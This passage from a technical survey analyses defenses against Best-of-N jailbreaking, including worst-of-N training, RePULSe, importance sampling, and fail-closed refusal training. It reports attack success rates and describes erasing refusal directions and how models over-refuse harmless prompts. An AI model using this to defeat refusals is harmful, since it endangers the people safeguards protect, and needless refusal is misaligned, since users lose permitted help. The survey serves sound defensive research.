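Ideal training also succeeds if the aim is to make the attacker need more attempts. In the Beta example, an attacker needs 18 attempts per request to succeed on half the requests against the base policy, and about 275,000 against the trained one. The increase is much smaller for requests with a high *q* or a few weak wordings.

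Training does not make repetition less useful relative to a single attempt. For one request, the ratio between the chance of success in *N* attempts and the chance in one is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*] / *p* = 1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1)

Every term after the first gets larger as *p* shrinks, so the ratio grows toward *N*. Before training, 1,000 attempts at a request with *q* = 10% are 10 times as likely to succeed as a single attempt, and after training with *n* = 4 they are about 950 times as likely. Across all requests in the Beta example, training raises the ratio from about 10 to about 51.

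Training can reduce or increase the number of percentage points that repetition adds to an attacker's success rate. For the request with *q* = 10%, going from one attempt to 1,000 adds 90 points before training and 9.5 after it. If *q* is 90%, a single attempt usually succeeds before training, so repetition adds only 10 points. After training, a single attempt succeeds 66% of the time, and repetition adds 34 points.

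## Training for the worst of several samples

Best-of-*n* distillation improves the single response that an ordinary user sees. An attacker who samples repeatedly gets the worst of several responses, so a developer might do better to train the model to improve that worst response directly. InfAlign, a method that Balashankar and colleagues at Google presented at ICML in 2025, trains a model for the way someone will later select among its samples. A developer can train for the best of *n* samples if they plan to use best-of-*n* selection, or for the worst of *n* if they expect jailbreaking.

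### One response and the worst of four

The ordinary win rate, which compares single responses, equals the average calibrated reward, or rank, of the trained policy's responses. Raising a response's rank by 0.1 therefore increases the win rate by the same amount whether the rank starts at 0 or at 0.9.

A worst-of-*N* comparison samples *N* responses to the same prompt from each of two policies and compares the lowest-scoring response from each. A response matters only if it is the worst of its set. Before training, a response at rank 0.1 has a 73% chance of being the worst of four, which is the chance that the other three all rank higher, while a response at rank 0.9 has a 0.1% chance. Improving good responses therefore hardly affects the result, and a policy that uses KL divergence to improve them has less left for improving the bad ones.

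Let *F*(*u*) be the chance that one response from the trained policy has a rank below *u*. All *N* of its responses rank above *u* with probability (1 − *F*(*u*))^*N*. The worst of the base policy's *N* responses falls at rank *u* with density *N*(1 − *u*)^(*N*−1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all ranks gives the formula that Balashankar and colleagues prove:

Worst-of-*N* win rate = *N* ∫₀¹ (1 − *F*(*u*))^*N* (1 − *u*)^(*N*−1) d*u*

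Without training, *F*(*u*) = *u* and the win rate is 50% for any *N*. When *N* = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary win rate.

### Finding the right reward

The researchers prove that for any way of selecting among samples, there is a reward for which ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the optimal policy. A developer can therefore keep the usual training software and change only the reward, but the proof constructs this reward from the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance.

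A second theorem gives a more useful description. The reward for a response should equal the rate at which the win rate rises when the policy makes that response slightly more likely. For worst-of-*N*, the reward at rank *u* is

Φ(*u*) = −*N*² ∫ᵤ¹ (1 − *v*)^(*N*−1) (1 − *F*(*v*))^(*N*−1) d*v*

Each of the two factors inside the integral is the probability that one policy's other *N* − 1 responses all rank above *v*. If any of those responses ranks below *v*, moving a response past *v* can't change which policy wins.

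At the start of training, when *F*(*v*) = *v*, this reward is −(16/7)(1 − *u*)⁷ for *N* = 4. Moving a response from rank 0 to 0.1 then raises its reward by 52% of the difference between the worst and best responses' rewards, while moving one from 0.9 to 1 raises its reward by one ten-millionth of that difference.

The reward depends on *F*, and *F* depends on the reward, so the researchers compute one from the other repeatedly until neither changes. Doing this with a real language model would require evaluating an enormous number of possible responses. They avoid this by proving that, if no two responses tie, the ideal policy's worst-of-*N* win rate and KL divergence don't depend on the base policy or the reward model, so they can search for a good reward in a toy model whose "responses" are just numbers between 0 and 1, and use the same reward to train any language model.

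### Ranking, transforming and training

Before training, the practical algorithm draws *K* = 100 responses to each training prompt from the base policy and scores them with the reward model. When the policy generates a new response during training, the algorithm estimates its rank among those 100. It then transforms the rank into a reward and trains the policy on it using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. Balashankar and colleagues estimate that the ranking step took about 29% of their total training time.

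For worst-of-4, they chose the transformation

−*e*^(−10*u*)

This reward is −1 at rank 0, −0.37 at rank 0.1, −0.007 at the median and almost exactly 0 at the top. Moving a response from rank 0 to rank 0.1 therefore gains 63% of the available reward, and moving it to the median gains more than 99%. Above the median, further improvement adds so little reward that the KL penalty usually outweighs it, so training concentrates on the lowest ranks.

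Best-of-*n* distillation uses the logarithm of a response's estimated rank as its reward. This also rewards improvement most at low ranks, but it still rewards improvement at higher ranks. A response that scores below all 100 samples has an estimated rank of 0, so its reward would be minus infinity unless the developer set a floor.

The KL penalty applies to the policy's individual responses, not to the worst of *N* samples. The researchers explain that people will also use the model for tasks unrelated to jailbreaking, so its ordinary responses should stay close to the base policy's. If the penalty applied to the worst of *N*, the problem would reduce to ordinary training.

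### The three rewards compared

In the toy model, Balashankar and colleagues compared this transformation with the logarithm and with the identity, which uses the rank itself as the reward. The identity is the best choice for the ordinary win rate. For the worst of two or four responses, the logarithm beat the identity, and the reward they had found by repeated computation beat both. The simpler −*e*^(−5*u*) did nearly as well as that reward for *N* = 2, as did −*e*^(−10*u*) for *N* = 4.

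The table uses their formulas to compare the ideal policy for each reward, with the penalty weight set so that all three policies have a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, the same as exact best-of-4. The lower rows show the chance *p* of a harmful answer after training, for different values of *q*, the chance under the base policy. These rows assume that the reward model scores every harmful response below every safe one.

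| | *u* | log *u* | −*e*^(−10*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 80.4% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Worst-of-4 win rate | 92.1% | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| *p* if *q* = 1% | 0.04% | 0.000001% | practically 0 |
| *p* if *q* = 10% | 0.47% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| *p* if *q* = 50% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| *p* if *q* = 90% | 61% | 66% | 76% |

The identity is a poor defense against repeated sampling because it makes rare harmful answers at most about 28 times rarer, however rare they already were. An attacker can compensate with about 28 times as many attempts. The logarithm lowers *p* to *q*⁴, and −*e*^(−10*u*) lowers it even further for rare harmful answers. No real training run would reach the values near zero.

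The order reverses for requests that the base policy usually answers harmfully, which are also the easiest for an attacker. If *q* is 90%, all the safe responses are in the top tenth, where −*e*^(−10*u*) is nearly flat, so training rewards them barely more than the harmful responses just below.

One advantage of the flat top is that it amplifies the reward model's errors at the top of the ranking less. If the reward model wrongly ranks a harmful response at the very top, that response becomes about five times as common under the identity and four times under the logarithm, but only 2.4 times under −*e*^(−10*u*).

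### The experiment on harmlessness data

In their experiment with PaLM-2 S and Anthropic's harmlessness data, Balashankar and colleagues also tested training for the worst of four samples. They first fine-tuned the model on the responses people had preferred to produce the base policy. A reward model of the same size, trained on about 42,000 comparisons, scored responses during reinforcement learning. The larger PaLM-2 M, which was about 77% accurate, served as a separate judge.

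Besides BoNBoN and BOND, the baselines were reinforcement learning on the raw scores and IPO, an earlier method whose objective corresponds to the identity transformation. For each method, the researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty and plotted the worst-of-4 win rate against KL divergence. InfAlign's win rate was up to 5% higher than the best baseline's. Of the exponential transformations they tried, −*e*^(−10*u*) did best, as the toy model had predicted. InfAlign also beat the baselines in a test with *N* = 32. The 3–8% range in the abstract includes experiments on helpfulness and summarization, in which the researchers trained for the best of *N*.

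The transformation probably doesn't account for the whole 5%. In theory, −*e*^(−10*u*) beats the logarithm by 1.7 percentage points at KL divergences of both 0.19 and 0.64 nats. With the identity, InfAlign also beat BoNBoN and BOND on the ordinary win rate, where the identity and the logarithm should be almost equally good. Some of its advantage may therefore come from ranking the responses in advance or from more effective optimization. The article attributes the gain to "calibration based on the median rewards per-prompt", a step that doesn't appear in its algorithm.

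Another experiment tested whether calibration makes a reward model more robust to misleading cues. The researchers added a stock refusal phrase to the preferred responses in the harmlessness training data, so that a reward model could learn to rely on the phrase alone. They then tested calibrated and uncalibrated reward models on pairs in which the worse response contained the phrase. The calibrated model was more accurate.

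Ranks alone can't explain this difference, because replacing scores with ranks never changes which of two responses to a prompt comes out ahead. The researchers trained the calibrated reward model separately, and that training presumably made it more robust. Because calibration keeps responses in the same order, it also can't correct a reward model that scores a harmful response above a safe one.

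### Why a high win rate can hide a successful attack

The worst-of-*N* win rate measures improvement over the base policy, not how often an attacker succeeds, and Balashankar and colleagues report no attack success rates. A trained policy wins a comparison whenever its worst response scores higher than the base policy's worst response, even if both are harmful.

Exact best-of-4 distillation makes the problem clear. Suppose the base policy answers a request harmfully half the time and the reward model ranks every response correctly. Training lowers the chance of a harmful answer to 6.25% per attempt. The results for different numbers of attempts are:

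| *N* | Worst-of-*N* win rate | Attack success, base policy | Attack success, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 94% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.998% | practically 100% | 99.8% |

With 100 attempts, the trained policy wins almost every comparison, but the attacker still gets a harmful answer almost every time. The worst of 100 responses has an average rank of about 0.01 under the base policy and about 0.29 under the trained policy. That is a large improvement, but every response below rank 0.5 is harmful in this example. As *N* grows, the win rate approaches 100% for any request, regardless of *q*.

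When *N* is small, rare harmful answers barely affect the worst-of-*N* win rate, much as they barely affect the ordinary win rate. If *q* is 1%, a policy that stopped giving harmful answers to the request but was otherwise unchanged would have a worst-of-4 win rate of only 52%. On requests like this, a 5% gain could come entirely from better-worded refusals.

Balashankar and colleagues describe their worst-of-*N* setting as a model of best-of-*N* jailbreaking, but it leaves out the attack's random changes to the prompt and samples all *N* responses to the same wording. The experiment therefore did not test whether the training also protects against altered prompts.

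The tests also used only 4 or 32 samples, while Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The method would need much finer ranks to train against that many attempts. For *N* = 1,000, more than 99% of the reward available at the start of training comes from moving responses out of the bottom 0.25%, and ranks estimated from 100 samples are too coarse to identify those responses.

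The researchers came closer to measuring an attacker's effort in an experiment on helpfulness. They had the model generate responses until one scored above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses, up to a limit of 32, and counted the attempts. They did not run the equivalent test for safety, which would count attempts until the first harmful answer.

Other researchers do measure success directly. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which tests a different defense, reports attack success at six budgets from 1,200 to 7,200 randomly altered attempts. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) counts a request as broken if any of its attempts succeeds and also reports the average success rate per attempt. On one small model, the paper's training method reduced the number of broken requests under human-written jailbreaks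 but raised the average success rate, so a defense can look helpful on one absolute measure and harmful on another.

### Later research on training for several samples

No independent group appears to have repeated the harmlessness experiment, and most related work trains for the best of several samples. Tang (2025) trained models so that at least one of *k* answers would be correct, which improved results on code generation (*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*). Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) consider models that must satisfy several conflicting criteria, with a different selection algorithm for each (*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*).

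Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also train on ranks, which they estimate from between 1 and 20 base responses per prompt. They prove that the choice among a broad class of increasing transformations doesn't affect the optimal policy if the KL penalty is weak enough. With a very weak penalty, the policy produces only responses near the top of the ranking, so the shape of the reward lower down no longer matters.

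For −*e*^(−10*u*), however, the reward is so flat near the top that the penalty weight would have to be far below 0.0005. Balashankar and colleagues used weights between 0.01 and 0.09, so their choice of transformation still mattered. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre did not test safety, but in preliminary tests on chat and code they found that the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain rank. They attribute this to the difficulty of reaching the optimal policy in practice.

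Risk-averse training is closer to the defender's problem. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) maximizes the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. This measure uses the reward itself rather than a comparison with the base policy, so it doesn't approach 100% while the worst responses remain harmful. But *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a simple version of this training would discard most of its samples. With a 5% threshold, it would use only one response in 20.

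A developer could also train directly against the attack success rate. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the optimal policy for the mirror image of this problem, in which a model gets *k* attempts at a task and needs one success. They show that ordinary training on single responses gives the same policy if the reward for success on each prompt is multiplied by

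*k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1)

where *p* is the trained model's chance of success per attempt. The multiplier is small for tasks that the model already solves reliably, so training concentrates on the harder ones. In their experiments on mathematics and code, this approach matched a method that needs several responses per prompt, at a fraction of the cost.

The same multiplier applies to a defender who wants all *N* of an attacker's attempts to fail, with *p* as the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt. For *N* = 1,000, it is about 368 for a request with a *p* of 0.1%, but only 0.04 for one with a *p* of 1%. Training would therefore focus on requests that the model already refuses 99.9% of the time and have little effect on those it refuses 99% of the time, because a small improvement on the latter would not stop an attacker with 1,000 attempts. The same weighting that helps a model solve harder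 mathematics problems would barely improve a defender's weakest points unless the developer also trained for smaller values of *N*.

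## Finding and suppressing rare harmful outputs

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the policy generates that response during training. As harmful responses become rarer, the policy has fewer of them to learn from, and progress slows while *p* is still high enough for an attacker to succeed with thousands of attempts. One remedy is to train a second model that generates harmful responses much more often. A similar model can also help measure probabilities too small for ordinary sampling.

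### Why ordinary training stalls

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, samples a batch of responses from the policy, scores them with a reward model, and then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the probability *p* that a response is harmful is 0.0001, a run of 10,000 responses contains one harmful response on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

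Training runs usually draw far fewer responses per request. One experiment described below drew four responses to each of 20,000 prompts per pass, with 80 responses per update. If *p* were 0.0001 for every prompt, a pass would contain about eight harmful responses, so more than 99% of its 1,000 updates would contain none. Training can still reduce harmful responses indirectly, by making safe responses more likely or by penalizing similar bad ones.

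To see how strong the slowdown can be, suppose a policy has only one adjustable number, the log-odds of a harmful answer against a refusal. The average update to this number is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a harmful answer, so the updates shrink as *p* does. When *p* is small, 1/*p* grows at a constant rate, so each tenfold reduction in *p* takes ten times as long as the one before. Reducing *p* from 10% to 1% raises 1/*p* by 90, from 1% to 0.1% by 900, and from 0.1% to 0.01% by 9,000.

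Worst-of-*N* objectives increase the penalty for bad responses, but a penalty has no direct effect on a response that the policy never generates.

### A second model that looks for failures

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* proposes a method called RePULSe, which trains a second language model, the sampler, to generate low-scoring responses. The sampler can start as a copy of the policy. Its target distribution gives each response a probability proportional to

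(probability under the policy) × *e*^(−*c* × reward)

where *c* sets how strongly the target favors low rewards. Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer with a reward of −1 once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise gives a refusal with a reward of 1. With *c* = 5, the harmful answer gains a factor of *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to the refusal, so its share rises from 0.01% to 69%. Including the policy's own probability directs the sampler toward bad responses that the policy might plausibly give, not just any text that scores badly.

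At each training step, the sampler generates several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Because the sampler only approximates its target, the training program weights each response by its target probability divided by its probability under the sampler. It uses the weighted responses to bring the sampler closer to the target and to make the same responses less likely under the policy. The policy also generates responses and receives an ordinary REINFORCE update on them, which keeps the average reward high. The target changes as the policy changes, so the sampler must be updated throughout training.

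If a sampler always found the harmful answer in the one-number example, each update would change the log-odds by roughly the same amount, even as *p* shrank. Each tenfold reduction in *p* would then take about as long as the last.

The researchers train the sampler by minimizing a forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes it for missing responses that are common in the target distribution. They want it to find as many kinds of bad response as possible, since training can't directly suppress a kind that the sampler misses.

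The first attempt applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the sampler's responses. Almost all of these were bad, so the algorithm made the least bad ones more likely, and the policy soon learned to give bad answers. RePULSe instead lowers the probability of all the weighted responses.

### An experiment with exact probabilities

The researchers first tested RePULSe on a problem small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on a single prompt and limited its output to two tokens. An output was bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. To get the probability of a bad output, they added the probability that the first token was on the list to the probability that only the second was, which required considering about 50,000 possible first tokens. The reward came from a separate toxicity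 classifier.

Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs early in training but made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower probability, with almost the same average reward.

This run had no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, as in the refusal example at the start, the policy with the highest average return (reward minus the penalty) still gives some bad outputs, so making them any less likely must reduce the average return. RePULSe can make this reduction smaller but not eliminate it. In a version of the experiment with a large KL penalty, RePULSe produced fewer bad outputs than REINFORCE with an extra penalty for low rewards, at a similar average return.

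### Experiments with larger models

The researchers then trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with responses of up to 100 tokens. Both models are small by current standards. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with ones designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers counted a response as bad if its reward was below −5 for the first model or −7 for the second. Most responses below these thresholds were plainly unacceptable.

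RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, so its policy received half as many updates as the other methods' policies to keep the total number of samples equal. The researchers tested the trained models on held-out prompts, using 10,000 prompts with five samples each for SmolLM and 2,500 with four samples each for Llama. For both models, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of bad outputs, although on SmolLM the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. It also did better than a version that used the policy itself as the sampler, which suggests learning a separate sampler helped.

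Average return fell sharply when the researchers gave too much weight to suppressing bad responses, but more bad outputs remained when they gave too little.

These tests measured the average rate of bad outputs over many prompts, not how that rate varied between requests. The reward model that guided the training also scored the results.

The researchers ran one attack with many samples. For each of ten held-out requests, an automated search found text that made the trained model more likely to comply. They then drew 1,000 responses to the altered request and counted the attack as successful if any response scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though on Llama it did so at higher weights on suppression. With only ten requests, the outcome of one changes a training run's success rate by ten percentage points. The researchers also kept the wording of each altered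 request the same for all 1,000 responses, so the test does not show how well RePULSe resists Best-of-N jailbreaking.

RePULSe's advantage also depended on training for long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy took longer to converge, and the standard methods did much better than RePULSe because they could make twice as many updates with the same number of samples. A well-trained starting model may also be harder to improve, because a sampler that hardly ever finds a bad response has little to learn from. The sampler is also a risk, because a capable model trained to give harmful answers could do damage if someone stole or released it.

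### Estimating probabilities with importance sampling

Importance sampling also uses a model that gives harmful answers more often, but does so to estimate *p* for the original model. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling model, and each harmless response gets a weight of zero. The estimate of *p* is the sum of the weights divided by the number of all samples.

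Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the sampler gives it with probability 0.2. Each appearance is weighted by 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples, the answer appears about 100 times, for a total weight of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct value of 0.0001. The estimate would typically be off by about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be as accurate, and 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of not including this answer.

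The method is less efficient when there are many harmful answers with different weights. A response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 tokens. A good sampler therefore has to produce harmful answers often while otherwise staying close to the original model.

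### The 2026 study of tail risks

Angell and colleagues build their sampler by weakening a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, without retraining the model. To keep the sampler close to the original model, they can mix the two models' token probabilities, and they can use the sampler only for the beginning of a response and let the original model write the rest. After the switch, both probabilities are the same for every token, so the weight stops changing. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use the same sampler for every request.

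Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001, but ordinary sampling is itself unreliable for probabilities that low, even with 10,000 responses. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the method is least tested on the rarest failures.

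Like Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, discussed earlier, the other three models in the study answered many more requests harmfully when the researchers drew 10,000 ordinary samples per request instead of a single greedy answer, without any jailbreak. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had the same share with greedy answers but differed by ten percentage points with 10,000 samples, a gap that a test with one answer per request would have missed.

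Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to measure the effect of ordinary paraphrases. They had the language model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

The researchers checked these estimates by drawing 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when they used the paraphrase that importance sampling had estimated to be most dangerous. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. A developer who measures or suppresses harmful answers to only one wording may therefore miss most of the risk.

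Such estimates can also help predict the risk from new requests. If 1% of test requests have a *p* above some threshold, and new requests come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests is above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues tested this by using 30% of their paraphrases to make predictions about the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes this an easier test than predicting the risk from new requests.

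### Failures that the sampler misses

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the sampler can produce every harmful response that the original model can. Mixing the original model's probabilities into the sampler's guarantees this, but a harmful response may still be too rare to appear in the samples.

Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 0.00005, so that *p* is 0.0001. The sampler gives the first kind 20% of the time and the second once in 100,000 samples. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that the second kind never appears, and the estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value. If it appears, its weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 0.01, 100 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but almost any single run will underestimate the risk.

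The samples may not reveal the problem, because the harmful responses that did appear can all have similar weights. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) write in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". They also point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the rare output to build and tune its sampler, and that these may be hard to obtain.

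In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. That method's average estimates were 31% and 44% too low for two categories of harmful request and 129% too high for a third. Liu, Didier and colleagues' own method samples only from the original model but repeatedly copies the partial responses most likely to become harmful. Its errors were 14% to 26%.

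The comparison may understate what importance sampling can do. In two of the three categories, the retested sampler gave harmful answers less often than the original model did, so it was probably a poor sampler for those requests. Importance sampling also helps most when harmful answers are much rarer than they were in this test, where their probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%.

A sampler built for one definition of harm can also miss responses that a broader definition would include. Liu and colleagues showed this with a small story-writing model by lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic. When they reused samples drawn under the original definition, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the probability of a toxic story under the broader definition by up to 58%.

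Other methods target rarer events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues train the sampler's weights directly, without needing examples of the rare output, and tested their method on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These events involved particular tokens appearing, which a program can check exactly, so the result may not carry over to harmful answers.

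Such methods could help test the predicted effect of best-of-*n* training on requests whose remaining *p* is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. With *n* = 4, the prediction for *q* = 10% is within the range that Angell and colleagues tested, but the prediction for *q* = 1% is far below it. If a developer used the same sampler for training and testing, the result could be falsely reassuring, because any kind of harmful answer that the sampler missed would be absent from both.

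## Safety-trained models tested under thousands of attempts

Researchers have attacked several kinds of safety-trained model with thousands of randomly altered requests, but no published study appears to have done this to a model trained by best-of-*n* distillation. Tests of other kinds of training show how much protection is possible and how much less useful it makes the model.

### Circuit breakers

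Circuit breaking trains a model to output nonsense when it enters internal states associated with harmful answers. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B trained this way and succeeded on 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B without the training. Part of the gap may come from other differences between Llama 3 and the later Llama 3.1.

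*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the original models, using 25 altered versions of each of 450 requests. Circuit breaking lowered the success rate on Mistral 7B by an average of 56 percentage points. The improvement was much smaller on Llama 3 8B, probably because its developer had already trained it to refuse. The models used greedy decoding, and the measure was stricter than ASR@25. A request counted as a success only if the share of harmful answers exceeded a threshold that the researchers set using human labels.

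### Several independent ways to refuse

In many models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's internal state, a pattern of activity that grows stronger when the model reads a harmful request. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Zachary Coalson and Sanghyun Hong erased this pattern from Llama3-8B, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.5% to 92%. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened the pattern, by up to 83%.

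Their method trains a model to keep refusing when one pattern fails. In each of ten rounds, a program searches for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. It erases that direction and all those from earlier rounds, then trains the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests without them, so the model has to develop another way to refuse. For most models, a KL penalty on 4,700 harmless prompts keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's.

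The original model writes the refusals in the training data, much as a model generates its own training examples in best-of-*n* distillation. On Gemma2-2B, this led to a 47% lower attack success rate than training on responses prepared in advance, most of them written by another model.

Coalson and Hong then erased all ten directions from the trained Llama3-8B, and it still refused 99% of harmful requests. A version trained with only the newest direction erased in each round answered 97% of them when all ten were erased.

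Independent mechanisms should help against random changes because a successful change has to disable all of them. If a change disables each of four mechanisms 10% of the time, independently of the others, it disables all four in one of every 10,000 attempts on average. The same arithmetic applies to best-of-4 selection, where a harmful output is selected only if all four candidates are harmful.

However, nobody has shown that the failures are independent. Refusal survived when the researchers erased directions, but this doesn't show that a scrambled request would disable those directions separately. Five of the ten directions were clearly active when the trained Llama3-8B read harmful requests, and the jailbreaks weakened all five, by 10% to 58%. An alteration that makes a request hard to recognize as harmful could weaken every mechanism at once.

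### Results for up to 7,200 attempts

Coalson and Hong tested their method and four others with best-of-*N* jailbreaking. Refusal training (RT) teaches a model to refuse even after its answer has begun harmfully. CAT and LAT look for small changes that elicit harmful answers and train the model to resist them, CAT in the numbers that represent the prompt and LAT in the model's later internal states. DeepRefusal erases a single refusal direction at random places during training. The attack success rates were:

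| Training | Llama2-7B, 1,200 attempts | Llama2-7B, 7,200 attempts | Gemma2-2B, 1,200 attempts | Gemma2-2B, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4% | 98% | 73.9% | 82% |
| RT | 40.7% | 58% | 7.8% | 12% |
| CAT | 17.3% | 22% | 32.9% | 48% |
| LAT | 9.6% | 20% | 6.0% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% | 7.5% | 12% |

Fail-closed training cut the success rate of attacks on Llama2-7B by a factor of about 11 at 1,200 attempts and 7 at 7,200. It gave the lowest attack success rate on that model, but DeepRefusal and LAT did slightly better on Gemma2-2B.

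The number of requests behind these figures is not stated, but every rate at 7,200 attempts is an even number, as it would be with 50 requests. With that many, the difference between 8% and 12% on Gemma2-2B would be only two requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14% on Llama2-7B would run from about 7% to 26%.

A defense's results against other jailbreaks didn't predict how well it resisted repeated attempts. Against the six other jailbreaks, Llama2-7B gave harmful answers 2.2% of the time on average with RT and 8.8% with CAT. Under 7,200 altered attempts, the attack success rate was 58% with RT and 22% with CAT. On Gemma2-2B, however, RT did far better than CAT.

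The number of attempts also affects how training methods compare. On Gemma2-2B, DeepRefusal looks almost six times as safe as fail-closed training at 1,200 attempts, but only 1.5 times as safe at 7,200.

The HarmBench classifier, an automated judge, graded all the answers. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers did not test models that reason before answering.

### Signs of a plateau

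On Llama2-7B with fail-closed training, the success rate rises from 13.5% at 4,800 attempts to 14.0% at 7,200. The estimation method probably causes most of this apparent flattening.

Coalson and Hong used the attack's official program. If they also reshuffled the recorded attempts, as Hughes and colleagues did, a request that first succeeded on attempt 7,200 would count as one-sixth of a success at 1,200 attempts and five-sixths of one at 6,000. Reshuffling therefore raises the estimates for smaller *N*, so they can rise only slightly as *N* approaches the total number of attempts. Rates such as 13.9%, which no whole number of successes among 50 requests could produce, suggest that the published figures were calculated this way.

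To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the true success rate rises by about four percentage points with every doubling of attempts and never slows down. Reshuffling would turn this steady growth into a curve very close to the published one:

| Attempts | Steady growth | After reshuffling | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 3.5% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 2,400 | 7.6% | 11.5% | 10.7% |
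| 3,600 | 10.0% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| 4,800 | 11.6% | 13.6% | 13.5% |
| 6,000 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 7,200 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

The growth rate in this example is chosen to match the published figures at 1,200 and 7,200 attempts, but the four values in between are calculated from that rate. The data are therefore consistent with an attack whose success rate was still rising when the test ended. If the figures do come from reshuffling, the small rise between 6,000 and 7,200 attempts also means that at least one request first succeeded after attempt 6,000.

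This doesn't prove that success would keep rising at the same rate, because with so few successful requests, a slowdown could look similar. A longer run that recorded every attempt would show whether the rise slows.

### The cost in usefulness

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the results mean little without a measure of how often each model refuses harmless requests. Coalson and Hong tested this with 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

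| Training | Llama2-7B, harmless prompts answered | Gemma2-2B, harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 98% |
| RT | 30% | 40% |
| CAT | 20% | 64% |
| LAT | 10% | 76% |
| DeepRefusal | 60% | 34% |
| Fail-closed | 46% | 88% |

DeepRefusal had the lowest attack success rate on Gemma2-2B, but it made the model refuse two-thirds of these prompts. Fail-closed training let slightly more attacks succeed but kept the model far more useful. The loss of usefulness was greater on Llama2-7B, even though the researchers had trained that model on better answers to such prompts, written by Llama3-8B.

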